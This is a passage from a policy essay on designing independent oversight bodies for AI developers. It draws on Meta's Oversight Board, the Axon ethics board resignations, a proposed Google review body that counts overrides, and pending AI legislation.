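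The Board had asked Meta a reasonable question and received a misleading answer, which it could detect only with help from a leaker and a newspaper. Once the Board knew, its freedom to publish was valuable. Meta had created the Board to make the company's decisions more credible, so the Board's public accusation that Meta had misled it embarrassed the company in a way that a private complaint would not have.

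Meta can also avoid the Board by not consulting it. In January 2025 the company announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta made these changes without the Board's input. That April, the Board used rulings on particular posts to criticise the company for announcing the changes hastily. Later in the year, at Meta's request, the Board agreed to advise it on extending Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced the fact-checkers, to other countries.

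Founders can reduce this risk by giving the body the right to comment before the developer changes any policy the body uses as its standard. The body would still have no veto, but it could comment on whether to change a safety rule, not only on the details afterward.

### The campaign to extend the model to AI

Several members of the Board now want AI companies to accept similar oversight. Early in 2026, Board member Suzanne Nossel criticised the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she objected that the document has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights. Yoshino and Lemos repeat her objection.

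Nossel returned to the subject on 15 September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), which draws on her time at the Board to assess what effective oversight of advanced AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A review body serves a similar purpose if the developer accepts limits before it is tempted to break them and can't remove them once it is.

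The Oversight Board addressed AI developers directly on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Three weeks later, Board co-chair Evelyn Aswad raised "inconvenient questions" about independent evaluations in an article that appears in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*.

These writers have rare practical experience, but they also stand to gain if their model of oversight spreads. The Oversight Board still relies on Meta for money. Working with a second company would make the Board more credible and could bring in new funding, at a time when Meta seems to be re-evaluating the relationship. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no other company has publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

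The same article describes a case in which the Board published findings but had no formal way to make any of the companies respond. In July 2026 the Board released a study of ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Researchers in Australia asked the models for help with political criticism, such as protest materials and satire. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech than against governments that permit it, and they often cited local laws that didn't apply in Australia. The Board suggested that the companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models.

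The binding power of Meta's Oversight Board would also need adapting for AI, because a developer can't undo the release of dangerous information the way Meta can restore a post. A review body could still make binding decisions on narrow questions where an order would work, such as requiring the developer to keep a set of logs, repeat a badly run test or restore a redacted paragraph that reveals no real secret.

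### What resignation achieved at Axon

The resignations from Axon's AI ethics board in June 2022 show both the strength and the weakness of leaving. Axon had consulted the board about a limited police trial of drones armed with tasers, and a majority had advised against it. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a much larger plan than the trial.

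Members first objected publicly. Within days Smith paused the project and nine members resigned, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. The dispute drew wide press coverage. It is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because Smith announced it at about the same time and many other people had also criticised the plan.

The members of Axon's old board lost their access and their influence over the company's other products. Axon later set up a new advisory group. In 2019 the old board had advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon had agreed not to sell it at that time. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in the Canadian city of Edmonton were testing Axon cameras that could recognise people on a watch list. Axon described this as early research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led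 the old board, was concerned about the lack of public debate and outside vetting, but by then he had no formal way to make the company listen.

Campaigners have twice urged members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign. In July 2020, before the board had heard a case, a coalition urged its American members to resign unless they received power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). In February 2025, a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups urged the whole board to resign after Meta changed its policies.

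The Board continued its work both times. Its members kept the power to overturn Meta's decisions and question the company, though by staying they may also have helped it look accountable. Resignation makes most sense when the developer has stopped giving members information or has ignored them on the central issue, because they then have less to lose by leaving. A body can decide in advance which events would justify resigning. Members should also keep the right to explain their reasons in public, since the developer will otherwise describe the departures as routine.

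### Alex Turner's count of overrides

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, proposed a review body for Google that would count how often leaders override its findings on government AI contracts. The body would be mainly internal. At least four of its seven members would come from AI research and two from teams that work on public-sector contracts. The seventh would be someone from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. The chief scientist would appoint the members.

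The body would apply two standards. Google's AI could not select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and governments could not use it to profile people from bulk data without specific grounds to investigate them. The body would review contracts that might break either standard before Google signed them, and most other contracts afterwards.

Suppose the board finds that a contract would let software recommend targets faster than an officer could check them. Its members would have two business days to tell the chief scientist, who could proceed or refer the decision to the chief executive. If either executive went ahead despite the finding, the board would be entitled to a written explanation within 30 days. If a majority of members still disagreed after reading it, the yearly count of overrides would include the decision and list the level of the executive responsible.

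Turner would have the body report the total number of findings as well as the number of overrides, because three overrides could mean that leaders rejected three of four adverse findings or three of forty. The report still wouldn't tell staff how serious each finding was or what their leaders had allowed by overruling the body. The findings would stay confidential, and only the company could waive the legal privilege that protected them.

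Turner partly addresses this by also letting covered employees ask for the status of any government project they're assigned to. If they learned that leaders had overridden a finding, the company couldn't force them to keep working on the project or penalise them for asking to move. Google could therefore lose some of the engineers it needed to fulfil the contract if it overrode a finding.

The proposal also gives the body one real veto, which does not cover contracts. The company would need the body's approval to remove or weaken the monitoring that detects violations. By contrast, Turner was willing to give up the members' power to take a finding to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He included that power partly so he could concede it in negotiations.

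The members would depend on Google for their careers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that AI companies' internal teams meant to serve the public will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Turner proposes protecting members in pay and promotion decisions, but such rules are hard to enforce. An outside body could use Turner's best ideas without this dependence. It could send its count of refusals directly to all the developer's staff and have the developer promise that staff can decline the projects concerned.

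### Protection from closure

Turner's proposal also addresses how the DeepMind Health panel ended, since the company was able to close it without breaking any promise. Under the proposal, Google would have to give AI staff 30 days' notice, with reasons, before closing the review body or changing its powers. A notice of closure would have to disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance, and the body would keep all its powers during the notice period.

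The notice rule would also cover less obvious ways to weaken the body, such as cutting its budget, restricting its access or leaving a seat empty for more than 30 days. If a majority of members concluded that the company had seriously weakened the body, leaders would have 15 days to repair the damage. After that, the members would have to tell staff within 24 hours. Leaders could still close the body, but they would have to do so openly and probably at an awkward time.

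Vacancies can stop an oversight body from acting even when the law protects it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews government counterterrorism programmes. Brewminate reports that vacancies have often prevented it from operating and that only one of its 25 staff at the end of 2023 was identified as a technologist. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments since its creation. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three of its members, so the board still existed in law but had too few members to act.

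A developer's outside body needs similar protection in a contract. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, the remaining members should be able to fill it. Any company that takes over the developer's work should inherit the developer's duties to the body.

### What legal backing adds

A law can add to these promises by requiring outside review, setting a standard of independence that the developer can't relax, and attaching consequences to findings. According to another Lawfare article, such a system could be compulsory or optional, with limits on liability as a reward for developers that join.

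California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would make certification voluntary, so a developer that never sought it would face no review under the bill. The state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify developers, after considering their independence from the industry. A certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if someone sued it for certain harms. The organisation could revoke the certificate if the developer didn't meet its standards, so an adverse finding could deprive the developer of that defence.

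LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to such schemes because developers choose among competing verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own money if they judged a developer too favourably. In Transformer, the chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that promotes accredited private verifiers, argues instead that they are a good alternative now that federal agencies can't be independent of the president. Both arguments have some force, but the Gujarat experiment supports LawAI's concern about letting companies choose who checks them.

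The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits required by other laws, follow conflict-of-interest rules, and face public complaints about misconduct. The bill didn't oblige developers to commission audits or act on them, so it would have improved the quality of reviews only where another law or a contract called for them. Neither California bill had become law by the end of 2025.

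State laws may not last. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says it would undo most of the flagship AI laws that California, Illinois and New York have passed. Such a ban would override any requirement for outside review in a state measure such as Illinois's SB 315. Under the draft, the federal government could halt training of a dangerous model only through a court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days.

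Other proposals before Congress include the FRONTIER Act, which would embed outside evaluators in the leading companies and has sponsors from both parties and OpenAI's support, according to Broadband Breakfast. In early December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still described compulsory testing and support for independent evaluation as ideas under discussion. Ramzanali and Lenhart favour a new expert agency that could enforce safety testing and transparency.

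The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 applies across the industry but has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves under it. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of directors, but a company could hire a friendly auditor or ignore a critical one without breaking any law.

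The accord may even have made it easier to forget Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, a claim he finds plausible, but the company didn't mention Altman's promise.

A developer can give its promises some legal force without waiting for Congress. It could sign a contract with the trust that funds its review body and deposit, say, $1 million as security. If the developer missed a deadline to reply, blocked a report or closed the body without notice, the trustees could give part of the deposit to a charity with no link to either side, so the body's members would gain nothing from declaring a breach. The developer would then have to refill the deposit or announce that it was leaving the arrangement.
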